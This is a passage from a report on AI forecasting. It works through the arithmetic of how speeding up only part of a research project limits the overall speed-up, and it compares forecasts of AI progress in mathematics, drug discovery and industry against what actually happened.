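| AI proposes a successor to general relativity | Conceptual leap | None | Possibly decades | Mathematical consistency only |

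The last column matters most for speed. Suppose a research project takes ten years, with five spent developing ideas and five on experiments. If AI makes the development of ideas 100 times faster, the first part shrinks to 18 days. The experiments still take five years, so the project as a whole goes about twice as fast. In general, if AI speeds up a share $q$ of the work by a factor of $k$, the whole project speeds up by

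$$S = \frac{1}{(1-q) + q/k}.$$

With $q = 0.5$ and $k = 100$, $S$ is 1.98. An infinitely fast AI would raise it only to 2. Better judgement could help more than extra speed. If the AI chose experiments so well that the laboratory needed only 40 percent as many, the project would take about two years, almost five times as fast as without AI.

Amodei's forecast requires a tenfold speed-up, so everything that AI doesn't accelerate can take at most 10 percent of the original time. In the ten-year project, that leaves one year for all the slow experiments. Running experiments in parallel or replacing some with simulations would help, but a trial that has to follow patients for five years can't fit into that year, however many other trials run alongside it.

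The calculation also shows why a forecast's endpoint matters. Altman hopes for a candidate treatment for a major disease, which requires only the early part of drug development. An approved drug also needs clinical trials. If discovery takes three years and trials take nine, making discovery 100 times faster would produce a candidate in 11 days, but an approved drug would still take about nine years, down from 12. LEAP's experts expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 1.6 percent of sales of recently approved American drugs in 2027, 5 percent in 2030 and 25 percent in 2040. Superforecasters were more optimistic than the experts on this question, expecting 45 percent in 2040.

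By this formula, an overall speed-up of 1.7 in AI research requires a larger speed-up in the part of the work that AI affects. If AI affected half the work, it would have to make that half about 5.7 times as fast. The formula is only a rough guide, because it applies to steps done one after another, while companies run many experiments at once.

### Whether the misses share a pattern

The forecasts that expected progress too slowly were mostly about tasks with quick, reliable checks: Olympiad problems, FrontierMath, programming contests and famous theorems. The clearest example of a forecast that expected progress too quickly was about open-ended work inside companies, where a person often has to decide whether the result is any good. This fits the idea that forecasters underestimate AI where such checks exist and overestimate it elsewhere.

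The 2022 tournament seems to support this too. Forecasters underestimated the Olympiad result and AI's scores on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, but they overestimated progress in green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the machines removed 10,000. The green technology forecasts were about industry, however, and had little to do with AI or scientific discovery.

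The results also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they may share a cause. The superforecasters gave the four AI results probabilities of 9.3, 7.2, 20.1 and 2.3 percent. If the results were independent, the chance of all four would be about one in 32,000, which would be overwhelming evidence of bias. But if unexpectedly fast progress in language models produced all four, the chance could be as high as 2.3 percent, the probability given to the least likely result. The successes of 2026 have the same problem, because most of them came from similar models and training methods.

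Hardly any forecasts about experimental science can be checked yet. Company leaders rarely attach a date and a clear test to their claims about it, so few of those claims can be proved wrong. Kohli's prediction of dozens of Nobel-worthy breakthroughs isn't due until 2031, and Amodei's compressed century has no start date. LEAP's forecast for drug sales in 2027 will be one of the first to come due in a field where checking takes years. That forecast is only 1.6 percent, so it can't be too optimistic by much.
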